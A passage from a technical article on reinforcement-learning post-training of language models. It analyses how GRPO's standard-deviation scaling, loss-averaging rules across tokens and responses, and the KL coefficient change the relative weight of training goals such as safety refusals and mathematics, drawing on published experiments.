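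p(1 − p)s₊ − (1 − p)p s₋ = σ²(s₊ − s₋)

GRPO divides the update σ²(s₊ − s₋) by σ, which leaves σ(s₊ − s₋), so the update is proportional to σ instead of σ². Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call the GRPO result the group-standard-deviation identity and prove that it holds exactly for a group of any size, with the observed pass rate in place of p.

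Suppose half the prompts in a batch are safety prompts that the policy passes 95% of the time, and the other half are mathematics prompts that it passes 30% of the time. The table gives the average multiplier on s₊ − s₋ for each kind of prompt.

| Rule | Safety | Mathematics | Safety relative to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.218 | 0.458 | 0.48 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 0.117 | 0.412 | 0.29 |
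| No division, very large groups | 0.048 | 0.210 | 0.23 |
| No division, groups of eight | 0.042 | 0.184 | 0.23 |

Dividing by the spread doubles safety's relative weight in very large groups, but raises it by only about a quarter in groups of eight. This is because the policy passes all eight attempts on 66% of the safety prompts, and those groups produce no update with or without the division. Either way, safety prompts make up half the batch but have much less than half the influence, and that influence shrinks further as their pass rate approaches 100%.

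The multiplier is also the same at a 5% success rate as at 95%, so a safety goal that the policy almost always fails gets no more weight than one it almost always meets. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) avoids this by setting each task's weight from its average reward, but the strictest form of this rule puts almost all the weight on whichever task is currently worst.

### The difficulty bias

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, say the division creates a "question-level difficulty bias". Dividing by a small standard deviation gives questions that the policy almost always gets right or wrong more weight than they have in the undivided update. A question with a 50% success rate still produces the largest multiplier under GRPO, but the multiplier shrinks more slowly than in the undivided update as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%.

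The bias also affects how much of one goal training will give up for another. Without the division, training maximizes the average success rate, so a percentage point counts equally on every prompt. With it, in very large groups, training maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, which has a slope of 1/σ. If the success rate is 95% on safety and 30% on mathematics, the slopes are 4.6 and 2.2, so GRPO would give up about two points of mathematics for one point of safety. This is a distortion if the designer wants the highest average success rate, but a designer who cares most about the last few safety failures might prefer it.

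Liu and colleagues' experiments don't isolate this bias, because their method, Dr. GRPO, also removes a division by response length. Its main measured benefit was shorter wrong answers.

Groups with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers are common. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) tracked 512 prompts with eight responses each over 60 training steps. Of the groups with both right and wrong answers, 37% had a seven-to-one split at the first step and 43% at the last.

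### A controlled run on 6,000 prompts

Bay and Yearick first estimated the size of the shift using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They defined each problem's gradient mass as its share of the sum of the multipliers over all problems. Problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of the gradient mass under GRPO with very large groups, compared with 13.9% without the division.

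They then simulated training on 6,000 prompts, with groups of eight and starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. Over 150 steps, extreme prompts received 17.0% of the gradient mass under GRPO and 14.3% without the division. The quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 without the division.

The policy in this simulation is far simpler than a language model. Each prompt has a separate parameter that sets the probability of a correct answer, so learning one prompt never affects another. The run confirms the arithmetic but cannot show how two goals interfere when they share parameters. Step size may also explain part of the gap on hard prompts. Because σ is never above 0.5, dividing by it at least doubles every update at a given learning rate.

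A third version of the run followed DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. It redrew those groups and learned fastest, but needed 3.5 times as many samples. In the safety example, redrawing each prompt's group until it contained both passes and failures would raise safety's relative weight from 0.29 to 0.80. A sampling rule can therefore change the balance between goals more than dividing by the spread does.

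### The case for dividing

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division as a way of choosing step sizes. For a simplified policy, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's objective (how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move) is at most proportional to the variance of its reward. Prompts that the policy nearly always passes or fails have low reward variance, and therefore low curvature, which makes larger steps safe. Dividing by σ lets the policy move faster on those prompts.

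If different prompts' gradients also never interfere, the division multiplies their bound on convergence by 2.5 times the average σ. A factor below 1 means a faster guaranteed rate, and in their smaller runs the factor ended at 0.28 on easy problems and 0.45 on hard ones. But assuming no interference rules out conflict between goals, so the proof doesn't cover a batch in which learning mathematics makes the policy less safe. In practice, the prompts' gradients were nearly perpendicular at the start of training and less so later.

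Their second method, IS-GRPO, keeps the larger steps without changing the weights. It samples prompts in proportion to σ and then divides each update by σ. Extreme prompts appear less often but their updates are scaled up more, so the two factors cancel and the expected update points in the same direction as without the division. In the safety example, the relative weight would return to 0.23. The cancellation is only approximate in real training, because the code has to estimate σ from a few responses.

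### Group, batch or no scaling

A common alternative subtracts each group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Every prompt then has the same divisor, so the prompts keep the relative weights they would have without division. The division changes only the step size, and Adam cancels most of that change, though it can still alter the balance between the reward and a KL penalty. Comparing group scaling with either batch scaling or no scaling therefore tests the effect of the weights between prompts, but comparing the latter two with each other does not.

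In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for the batch divisor. They prove that the group-standardized advantage is a biased estimate, because a response's own reward affects the standard deviation that divides it. They also warn that advantages become very large when a group's rewards are nearly equal, but standardized values in a group of size G cannot exceed √(G − 1), so every advantage in a group of eight is below 2.7.

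One experiment trained models on just 30 competition questions. GRPO reached 95.0% on those questions and 0.0% on the next year's competition, while REINFORCE++ reached 71.0% and 2.5%. When the models had 16 attempts at each new question, GRPO scored 0.4% and REINFORCE++ scored 40.0%. But this version of REINFORCE++ also subtracts the batch mean instead of the group mean, so the divisor may not explain the difference. In a separate test on mathematics with Python tools, REINFORCE++ kept the group mean but estimated the KL penalty differently from GRPO.

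Ge and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, in which the three rules shared the same group mean and optimizer. They trained on mathematics with groups of eight and three random seeds. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they used the learning rate that worked best without scaling. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) compared group scaling with no scaling on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to make a target number. The table shows accuracy in percent.

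| Source | Task and model | Group | Batch | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Grade-school problems, easy, 1.5B | 97.2 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| | Grade-school problems, hard, 1.5B | 87.1 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| | Competition problems, level 2, 1.5B | 58.3 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| | Competition problems used in training, 7B | 85.9 | 85.4 | 86.1 |
| *REINFORCE++* | Logic puzzles | 55.7 | 62.1 | – |
| | Mathematics with tools, 7B | 22.6 | 24.1 | – |
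| *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* | Countdown, 1.5B | 60 | – | 85 |
| | Countdown, 3B | 86 | – | 84 |

Group scaling performs best on Ge and colleagues' smaller model, but the three rules are statistically indistinguishable on the larger one, which could already solve 68% of its training problems. On the smaller model, batch scaling also beats no scaling by 1.0 to 1.6 points. Those two rules weight prompts identically, so that lead must come from step size or chance. Either could also explain part of group scaling's further lead of 1.1 to 2.6 points.

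*Part I* found that dividing by the batch standard deviation gave better accuracy across six benchmarks than dividing by the group's, with the group mean subtracted in both cases. It trained the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard mathematics problems, with 128 prompts per step and eight responses to each. The paper presents these results as learning curves and attributes the gain to smaller gradients. It also traced instability to tiny divisors, but this instability arose with a batch-wide divisor, so it concerns step size rather than the balance between prompts.

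The mean should still come from the group. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) found that normalizing rewards across the whole batch made training almost useless for writing search queries, because differences in difficulty between queries dominated the advantages. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by a standard deviation worked best.

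Larger projects found little difference. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared all three rules and chose the batch divisor because it was "marginally better". *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning model, found no significant difference in accuracy or in how quickly responses lengthened.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the differences should be small. The standard deviation in mixed groups of eight is between 0.33 and 0.5, so group scaling can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.5. Larger groups and continuous rewards allow larger shifts.

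### Several goals in one batch

In *OneThinker*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the closest test of a trade-off between goals. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mix of image and video tasks, many with continuous rewards. They compared GRPO, Dr. GRPO and their own method, EMA-GRPO, which divides by a running standard deviation for each task.

| Task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | EMA-GRPO |
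|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Locating an event in time | 46.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| Locating an object in an image | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Locating an object in time and space | 34.5 | 34.0 | 38.1 |
| Tracking an object | 65.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Outlining an object | 62.3 | 61.2 | 64.2 |

Under Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, question answering rose by only 0.4 points, while tracking rose by 2.3. These scores don't match what Feng and colleagues expected, which was that Dr. GRPO would favour tasks with all-or-nothing rewards, such as mathematics questions, over tasks such as locating objects, whose rewards vary less. EMA-GRPO did best on all six tasks, so its advantage didn't come from trading one goal for another.

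EMA-GRPO's divisor for each task is the standard deviation of all the task's rewards pooled together, so it also grows when some prompts are easier than others. *GoLongRL* (2026) instead uses the root mean square of the standard deviations within prompts, because only reward differences within a prompt produce an update. In the safety example, *GoLongRL*'s divisor would make the average squared advantage equal for the two goals, but safety's expected update would still be 0.48 times that of mathematics, even with groups of eight.

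All these ratios assume that s₊ − s₋ has the same length for every goal, but Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt this in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*. They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on batches that sampled each task equally often. The squared length of the gradient was up to 15 times as large for programming as for mathematics in one mixture, and up to 33 times as large for simple arithmetic as for harder mathematics in another. The gradients therefore differed in length by factors of up to 3.9 and 5.7, more than the factor of two that separates σ from σ² in the example. Within a task, larger advantages went with larger gradients, but differences in advantages did not explain the differences in gradients between tasks. Programming had the largest gradients in its mixture but some of the smallest gains in reward.

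None of these experiments trains on a mix of safety and mathematics prompts and changes only the divisor. The claim that GRPO's division protects a nearly mastered safety goal is therefore an inference from the algebra. Testing it would require training on such a mix in separate runs, one with a group divisor and one with a batch divisor, and measuring safety and mathematics separately.

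## Averaging the loss over tokens or over responses

GRPO gives each response one advantage, but the training code computes a loss term for every token and then combines these terms into a single loss. The rule for combining them, called a reduction, determines how a response's length affects its influence on training. When one goal calls for short responses and another for long ones, the reduction also affects how much each goal counts.

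### Three reductions

Suppose response i has Tᵢ tokens and ℓᵢₜ is the loss on its token t. Developers mainly use three reductions for a group of G responses.

| Reduction | Formula | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Response averaging | (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ | The original GRPO |
| Token averaging | (1/Σⱼ Tⱼ) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ | DAPO |
| Fixed-length division | (1/(G · T_max)) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ | Dr. GRPO |

T_max is a constant, such as the maximum response length the training run allows. The weights below are for one response of 100 tokens and one of 4,000, with a T_max of 5,000.

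| Reduction | Each token, short response | Each token, long response | Whole short response | Whole long response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response averaging | 0.005 | 0.000125 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Token averaging | 0.00024 | 0.00024 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Fixed-length division | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Response averaging gives a token in the short response 40 times the weight of a token in the long one. The other two rules weight all tokens equally, so the long response as a whole gets 40 times the weight of the short one.

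The policy gradient contains no division by length. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so A · ∇ log π(y | x) is also a sum over tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO, conclude from this that response length should not appear in the objective. Dividing by a constant changes only the overall step size, and Adam cancels most of that change. For a designer who wants to maximize expected reward, dividing by a constant therefore adds no hidden weight, whereas response averaging multiplies each response's advantage by 1/Tᵢ.

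Token averaging and fixed-length division both weight tokens equally within a group, but token averaging can weight them differently between groups. The formula above divides by the number of tokens in the group, so each token in a group of long responses gets less weight. Other code divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which gives every token in the batch the same weight, as a fixed length does. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes token averaging this way.

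### Short refusals and long solutions

Suppose a batch contains ten refusals of dangerous requests, each 100 tokens long, and ten solutions to a mathematics problem, each 4,000 tokens long. The refusals contain 1,000 of the 41,000 tokens, so they get 2.4% of the weight if the code averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, and half if it averages over responses.

If the ten refusals answer one prompt and the ten solutions answer another, averaging over tokens within each group also gives the refusals half of the weight. So two developers who both report "token averaging" could be giving safety very different weights.

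With one reward per prompt, a coefficient meant to compensate for the 2.4% has to multiply the advantage or the loss. Multiplying the safety reward by 40 would have no effect, because GRPO's standardization would cancel that factor.

A goal's share of the loss terms can differ from its share of the gradient's length, because the gradients of different tokens can reinforce or cancel each other. If every token's gradient is equally long and their directions are unrelated, the length of their sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Averaging over the batch's tokens would then give the refusals a combined gradient about one sixth as long as the solutions', rather than one fortieth. Averaging over responses would give the refusals a gradient about six times as long as the solutions', even though each goal has half of the weight.

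Real token gradients vary in length and are correlated. A token that the model was almost certain to produce contributes very little, and a refusal may contain only a few uncertain tokens near the start. If all ten refusals earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and they contribute nothing under any reduction. The 2.4% is therefore a reason to measure the two gradients, but it can't replace that measurement.

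Length differences also matter when a model can choose how long to think. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between brief and long answers, and uses token averaging because response averaging would weaken the gradients on long answers. With response averaging, the model might learn less from the mode that handles the hardest problems.

### Why response averaging affects right and wrong answers differently

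Response averaging multiplies each response's gradient by Aᵢ/Tᵢ, its advantage divided by its length in tokens. Among right answers with an advantage of 1, a 100-token answer gets a weight of 0.01 and a 4,000-token answer gets 0.00025, so training favours the short one. Among wrong answers with an advantage of −1, the weights are −0.01 and −0.00025, so training discourages the long one less. As a result, right answers tend to get shorter and wrong answers longer.

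Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that this bias helps explain why responses lengthen during reinforcement learning. Many researchers had treated the longer responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, as a sign of improving reasoning. To test their explanation, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO.

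Responses grew longer under both methods as rewards rose. With GRPO they kept growing after rewards began to level off, while with Dr. GRPO the growth slowed. Across five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's reasoning performance was similar to GRPO's, but its wrong answers were substantially shorter. Responses from a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining also grew more under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO.

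These results fit the algebra, but Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, which shifts weight between easy and hard prompts and could also affect length. A run that changed only how the loss is averaged would give a cleaner estimate of the length bias.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that five open-source implementations of PPO divide the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that developers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because the code packs text into sequences of a fixed length. Responses in reinforcement learning vary in length, so the same division changes their relative weights.

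### Conflicting accounts of the bias

Published descriptions disagree about which reduction causes the bias and whether it favours short or long responses. Under token averaging, a token's weight doesn't depend on the length of its own response, so a 4,000-token wrong answer receives 40 times the total penalty of a 100-token one. Only response averaging spreads a fixed penalty over more tokens when a wrong answer is longer. Verma identifies this effect as the bias that Dr. GRPO removes, but wrongly attributes it to token averaging.

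Verma recommends switching to response averaging when responses get longer without becoming more accurate. If the wrong answers are the ones getting longer, switching would introduce the bias that Liu, Chen and colleagues say causes this.

Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon Perception-HD*, say that response averaging biases training towards shorter responses. Their model lists the objects in an image one by one. A good response for a crowded scene can exceed 30,000 tokens, while a less complete one may be a tenth as long. They divide the loss by a fixed length so that training doesn't discourage the model from finding more objects.

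Their description is correct for responses with positive advantages. Suppose one response has an advantage of 1.2 and 30,000 tokens, and a less complete one has an advantage of 0.8 and 15,000 tokens. Dividing by length gives 0.00004 and 0.00005, so training favours the less complete response. But if the shorter response has a negative advantage, dividing by its smaller length strengthens the penalty for stopping early. Response averaging could therefore help or hurt completeness, depending on which responses the model samples.

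Training with reinforcement learning improved the model's score by 1.5 points on scenes with up to two objects and by 21.5 points on scenes with more than 300. Chaybouti and colleagues also trained on the same curated data without reinforcement learning, which gave a smaller improvement on dense scenes. That comparison supports reinforcement learning as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fixed-length division.

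The two pressures on length start out equally strong. Standardized advantages add up to zero, so the right answers in a group have the same total weight as the wrong ones, whatever the accuracy. If right and wrong answers have similar lengths, the average length may hardly change even as right answers get shorter and wrong answers get longer, so a developer who tracks only the average could miss both changes.

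### The case for token averaging

DAPO's developers chose token averaging so that each token would count equally in training, whether its response was long or short. According to *Part I*, they were concerned that response averaging makes it harder to learn from long, complex answers. Response averaging also weakens the penalty on long answers that ramble or repeat themselves. In DAPO's own ablation, adding token averaging raised accuracy on AIME only from 41% to 42%, though the developers also reported more stable training.

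Token averaging gives more influence to whichever answers in a group are longer, the right ones or the wrong ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization*, found that wrong answers were significantly longer than right ones and dominated the gradient under token averaging. They also report that when this is combined with looser limits on how far a token's probability may fall, the model can quickly suppress the uncertain tokens that matter most for its reasoning, and its responses become shorter and less varied.

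Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, derive the size of the effect for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of G answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one has −√(k/(G − k)). Let T₊ and T₋ be the average lengths of the right and wrong answers, and let δ₊ and δ₋ be the average token terms on each side, before multiplying by the advantage. The right answers contain kT₊ tokens, so their terms add up to

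kT₊ · √((G − k)/k) · δ₊ = √(k(G − k)) · T₊δ₊

The same calculation for the wrong answers gives −√(k(G − k)) · T₋δ₋. Dividing by the total number of tokens, N, gives the objective under token averaging:

(√(k(G − k)) / N) · (T₊δ₊ − T₋δ₋)

If wrong answers are twice as long on average, their side has twice the weight, however many answers are wrong. Under response averaging, the lengths disappear from this formula:

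(√(k(G − k)) / G) · (δ₊ − δ₋)

Here δ₊ and δ₋ are averages of each response's own average, so every response on a side counts equally.

Balanced Aggregation averages the loss over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weights the two averages by k/G and (G − k)/G. This balances right and wrong answers in the same way as response averaging, but longer responses count for more within each set. For a group with two right and two wrong answers, the shares of the total weight are as follows.

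| Response | Token averaging | Response averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | 2.3% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Right, 300 tokens | 6.8% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 22.7% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | 68.2% | 25% | 37.5% |

Liu, Liu and colleagues get almost the same weights by keeping token averaging but computing the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over tokens instead of responses. With one right answer of 100 tokens and one wrong answer of 4,000, the advantages become 6.3 and −0.16 per token, so their totals over the two answers are equal in size. Within a group, the relative weights match those of Balanced Aggregation. The methods differ only in how much weight the whole group gets, which depends on the share of tokens in right answers here and on the share of answers that are right in Balanced Aggregation.

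Whether token averaging needs correcting depends on how the designer wants to weight answers. The policy gradient uses the sum of each answer's token terms, and T₊δ₊ is the average of that sum over right answers. Multiplying by length is therefore a distortion only if the designer wants right and wrong answers to have equal weight per token. Even when it isn't a distortion, it could make updates noisier or interact badly with clipping.

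Huang and colleagues support their account with training curves in which the loss stays far above zero under token averaging but close to zero under the other two rules. These curves confirm that wrong answers are longer, but they are weak evidence that the resulting updates are worse. Before the policy changes, the loss under token averaging is just minus the average advantage per token. If there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers, averaging 500 and 1,000 tokens respectively, the loss is already 0.33 at the start.

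### Neither standard rule wins throughout

Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris, changing only the loss reduction. Each group had 16 responses, and training lasted 500 steps. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics and coding benchmarks at its highest point and at the last step.

| Training data and model | Response averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
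|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8% / 34.5% | 36.0% / 33.6% | 36.3% / 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5% / 44.8% | 48.8% / 43.6% | 49.3% / 47.0% |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1% / 31.7% | 35.4% / 32.9% | 34.2% / 33.2% |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1% / 46.1% | 48.4% / 43.5% | 48.8% / 46.4% |

Of the two standard rules, token averaging has the higher peak accuracy in three of the four settings, and response averaging has the higher final accuracy in three. Most of the gaps are around one point or less. Balanced Aggregation has the highest final accuracy in three settings, but it leads by more than half a point in only one. The table has no error bars, so a second set of runs could reverse many of these rankings.

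According to Huang and colleagues, token averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and response averaging suits Qwen3-1.7B. They argue that equal weight per response is more harmful for Qwen2.5-Math-7B because its responses vary more in length, and that token averaging is less balanced for Qwen3-1.7B because it has a larger gap between right and wrong answers. This explanation fits the algebra, but it is hard to test with two models, and the results in the table don't fully follow the pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended with higher accuracy under response averaging on DAPO-17k, and Qwen3-1.7B had a higher peak under token averaging on Polaris.

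*Part I* found a similar split with two versions of Qwen3-8B. Token averaging gave faster learning and higher accuracy for the base version, especially on hard problems, while response averaging did better in most settings for the version already trained to follow instructions. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' account, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model and Qwen3-1.7B is not. *Part I* suggests that weighting every token equally matters less for a model that already reasons well, but it doesn't test that explanation separately.

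Comparisons between complete methods are less informative about token averaging. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that DAPO beat GRPO by 1.5 to 1.9 points on average across six mathematics benchmarks, with three models. DAPO also changes the limits on each update, so its lead may not come from token averaging.

All of these experiments use one task and mostly measure accuracy. None mixes short refusals with long solutions and measures the effect on safety. The small gaps in mathematics therefore don't show that the reduction is unimportant in a mixed batch, where average lengths can differ by a factor of 40 between goals.

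### A stronger length bias in GSPO

Developers often make several updates from one batch of responses. To account for the policy's changes since it wrote them, the code multiplies each token's term by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It also clips the ratio, which stops a term from contributing once its probability has moved too far in the intended direction. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

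sᵢ = (π(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x))^(1/Tᵢ)

Lambert writes that this normalization by length prevents length bias. It does keep the ratio on a similar scale for short and long responses, so one clipping range can serve both. But differentiating sᵢ brings the exponent down in front of the gradient:

∇sᵢ = sᵢ · (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ ∇ log π(yᵢₜ)

Each response's gradient still has the factor 1/Tᵢ, as it does under response averaging. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) remove this factor in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* with a method called LUSPO, which multiplies each response's loss by the response's length.

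They argue that the bias does more damage in GSPO because clipping changes the balance between right and wrong answers. GSPO clips whole responses, so it discards many more tokens than GRPO does. In their runs, a response with a positive advantage stopped contributing once its ratio rose above 1.0025, while one with a negative advantage stopped once its ratio fell below 0.998. The lower limit is closer to 1, so clipping removes more wrong answers, and the remaining update comes mostly from right ones. Dividing by length favours short responses among those right answers.

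Response length changed as predicted. With the same settings, the responses of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. The table compares GSPO with LUSPO.

| Model and measure | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four mathematics benchmarks | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average response length | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 83.6% |
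| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2025 | 59.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average response length | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average of six image-reasoning benchmarks | 43.6% | 45.6% |

GRPO scored 44.0% on the image-reasoning benchmarks, slightly above GSPO. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics problems to the image data, responses grew longer even under GSPO, because solving those problems takes more steps. LUSPO still scored higher than GSPO, at 45.9% compared with 43.6%.

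These runs also show how a reduction can act like an extra reward. The reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for the right format, and it subtracted up to 0.3 for excessive length. On the text tasks, the length penalty began only at 28,672 tokens, far above the average response, so the reward function did not directly depend on length below that point. Yet changing the reduction alone made responses about 50% to 60% longer. A designer who looked only at the reward function would not expect this effect.

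LUSPO's gains in accuracy came with longer responses, which take more compute to generate. This is probably worthwhile for competition mathematics. For a chat assistant that is also meant to be concise, removing GSPO's pressure towards brevity could mean adding an explicit length reward in its place.

### Sums and averages in direct preference training

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It faces the same choice between summing and averaging. Let R(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), which measures how much more likely the model has become to write a response than the reference model. DPO's loss for a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂ is

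−log σ(β(R(y₁) − R(y₂)))

Each R(y) is a sum over the tokens of the response. Length-normalized DPO divides this sum by the number of tokens. SimPO, another preference method, also averages over tokens, but it uses the model's own log-probabilities without a reference model and requires the preferred response to score higher than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

Suppose the preferred response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Training raises the log-probability of every preferred token by 0.01 and lowers that of every rejected token by 0.01. In DPO, R is 4 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one, so the preferred response supplies 80% of the gap. If the lengths were swapped, the rejected response would supply 80%. With averaging, each response supplies half in both cases.

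Summing therefore gives more influence to the longer response, whichever one the annotators preferred. It also makes length a source of implicit reward, which averaging does not. If the model's log-probability for each token is 0.01 higher than the reference's, a 400-token response has four times the R of a 100-token response. If each token has become less likely, the longer response has the lower R.

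*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the sum as an implicit penalty on verbosity, because a long response has a lower total log-probability. At an average of −0.5 per token, for example, a 400-token response totals −200 and a 100-token response totals −50. This applies to raw log-probabilities, but DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, so when training starts from the reference model, R is zero for every response regardless of length.

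The argument applies better to SimPO, which has no reference model to subtract. If SimPO summed log-probabilities instead of averaging them, the sum for a preferred response of 400 tokens would start 150 lower than the sum for a rejected response of 100. The loss would keep pushing up the long response's probability to close a gap that came mostly from its length. Meng, Xia and Chen, who introduced SimPO in 2024, tested a version without the division by length and found that it produced long, repetitive text, even though summing log-probabilities supposedly penalizes verbosity.

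*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also states that length-normalized DPO reduces length gaming but can make models worse at following instructions. It gives no measurements for this claim. One possible reason, from the algebra, is that averaging weakens the signal from each token of a long response, including the tokens that carry out a detailed instruction.

Averaging also changes the meaning of β. If every response has T tokens, length-normalized DPO with coefficient β is equivalent to ordinary DPO with coefficient β/T. Matching ordinary DPO at the common setting of β = 0.1 therefore requires a length-normalized β of 20 for responses of 200 tokens and 200 for responses of 2,000. A developer who switches from sums to averages without changing β makes the preference signal per token hundreds or thousands of times weaker.

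No single conversion of β works when response lengths vary. In DPO, β sets how far the model must move from the reference over the whole response to express a preference of a given strength. After averaging, it sets the movement per token. The model must then move ten times as far in total on a 2,000-token response as on a 200-token one to reach the same score. In a dataset with short safety examples and long technical ones, the same β lets the model drift much further from the reference on the technical ones.

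### Averages of averages

Splitting a batch to fit it into memory can also change the reduction. With gradient accumulation, the code processes several smaller batches, called micro-batches, and adds up their gradients before updating the model. If it averages the loss over the tokens in each micro-batch and then averages those results, every micro-batch counts equally, however many tokens it contains.

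In October 2024, developers at Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning language models, pointed out this error in widely used training code. Splitting a batch into micro-batches should have given the same loss as processing it whole, but it did not. The fix was to sum the token losses from all the micro-batches and divide once by the total number of tokens. Hugging Face corrected its Transformers library the same month.

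The error can greatly change the balance between goals. In the earlier example, the refusals get the correct 2.4% of the weight if ten micro-batches each hold one refusal and one solution, but half of it if one micro-batch holds all ten refusals and another holds all ten solutions. With one response in each micro-batch, the code averages over responses even if its settings specify token averaging. Sorting responses by length to save computation, or grouping them by task, makes the error worse.

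Training on several processors creates the same problem when each one averages over its own tokens before the system averages their gradients. Dividing by the total token count across all processors avoids this. So does dividing by a fixed length, if every processor uses the same constant and handles the same number of responses. Without either fix, moving a run from eight processors to sixteen can change the weight of safety relative to mathematics.

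## The KL coefficient and other auxiliary terms

Rescaling all the rewards together leaves the balance between them unchanged, but it changes their weight relative to any term that the code doesn't rescale. The usual example is the KL penalty, which Lambert describes as the most popular safeguard, as of 2026, against a policy learning too much from its reward model. The penalty is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, and a nat has no fixed relation to a reward point. The KL coefficient β therefore sets how many reward points are subtracted for each nat of drift from π_ref.

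### How the reward's scale sets the strength of the penalty

If training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL penalty and reaches the optimum, the resulting policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The optimal policy depends on the reward r and the KL coefficient β only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.04, the optimal policy is e^2.5, or about 12, times as likely to write the higher-reward response. If the developer changes the reward's scale from 0–1 to 0–10 and keeps β the same, it becomes e^25, or about 70 billion, times as likely.

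Training usually stops well before the optimum, but the same exchange rate applies at every step. If g_r is the gradient of the expected reward and g_KL is the gradient of the penalty, the update is g_r − β g_KL. GRPO divides the reward part by the group's standard deviation σ and leaves the penalty as it is:

g_r/σ − β g_KL = (1/σ)(g_r − βσ g_KL)

The factor 1/σ outside the bracket changes how much the prompt counts. Inside the bracket, the penalty's effective coefficient in raw reward points is βσ. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, reach the same result by working out which policies GRPO converges to. They cite a default β of 0.04 in early 2025 in TRL, Hugging Face's training library. With that default, the effective coefficient is 0.02 on a prompt where σ is 0.5 and 0.004 where σ is 0.1. In the example of the two responses, a σ of 0.1 raises the ratio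 from 12:1 to 70 billion:1.

### A penalty that weakens as the policy improves

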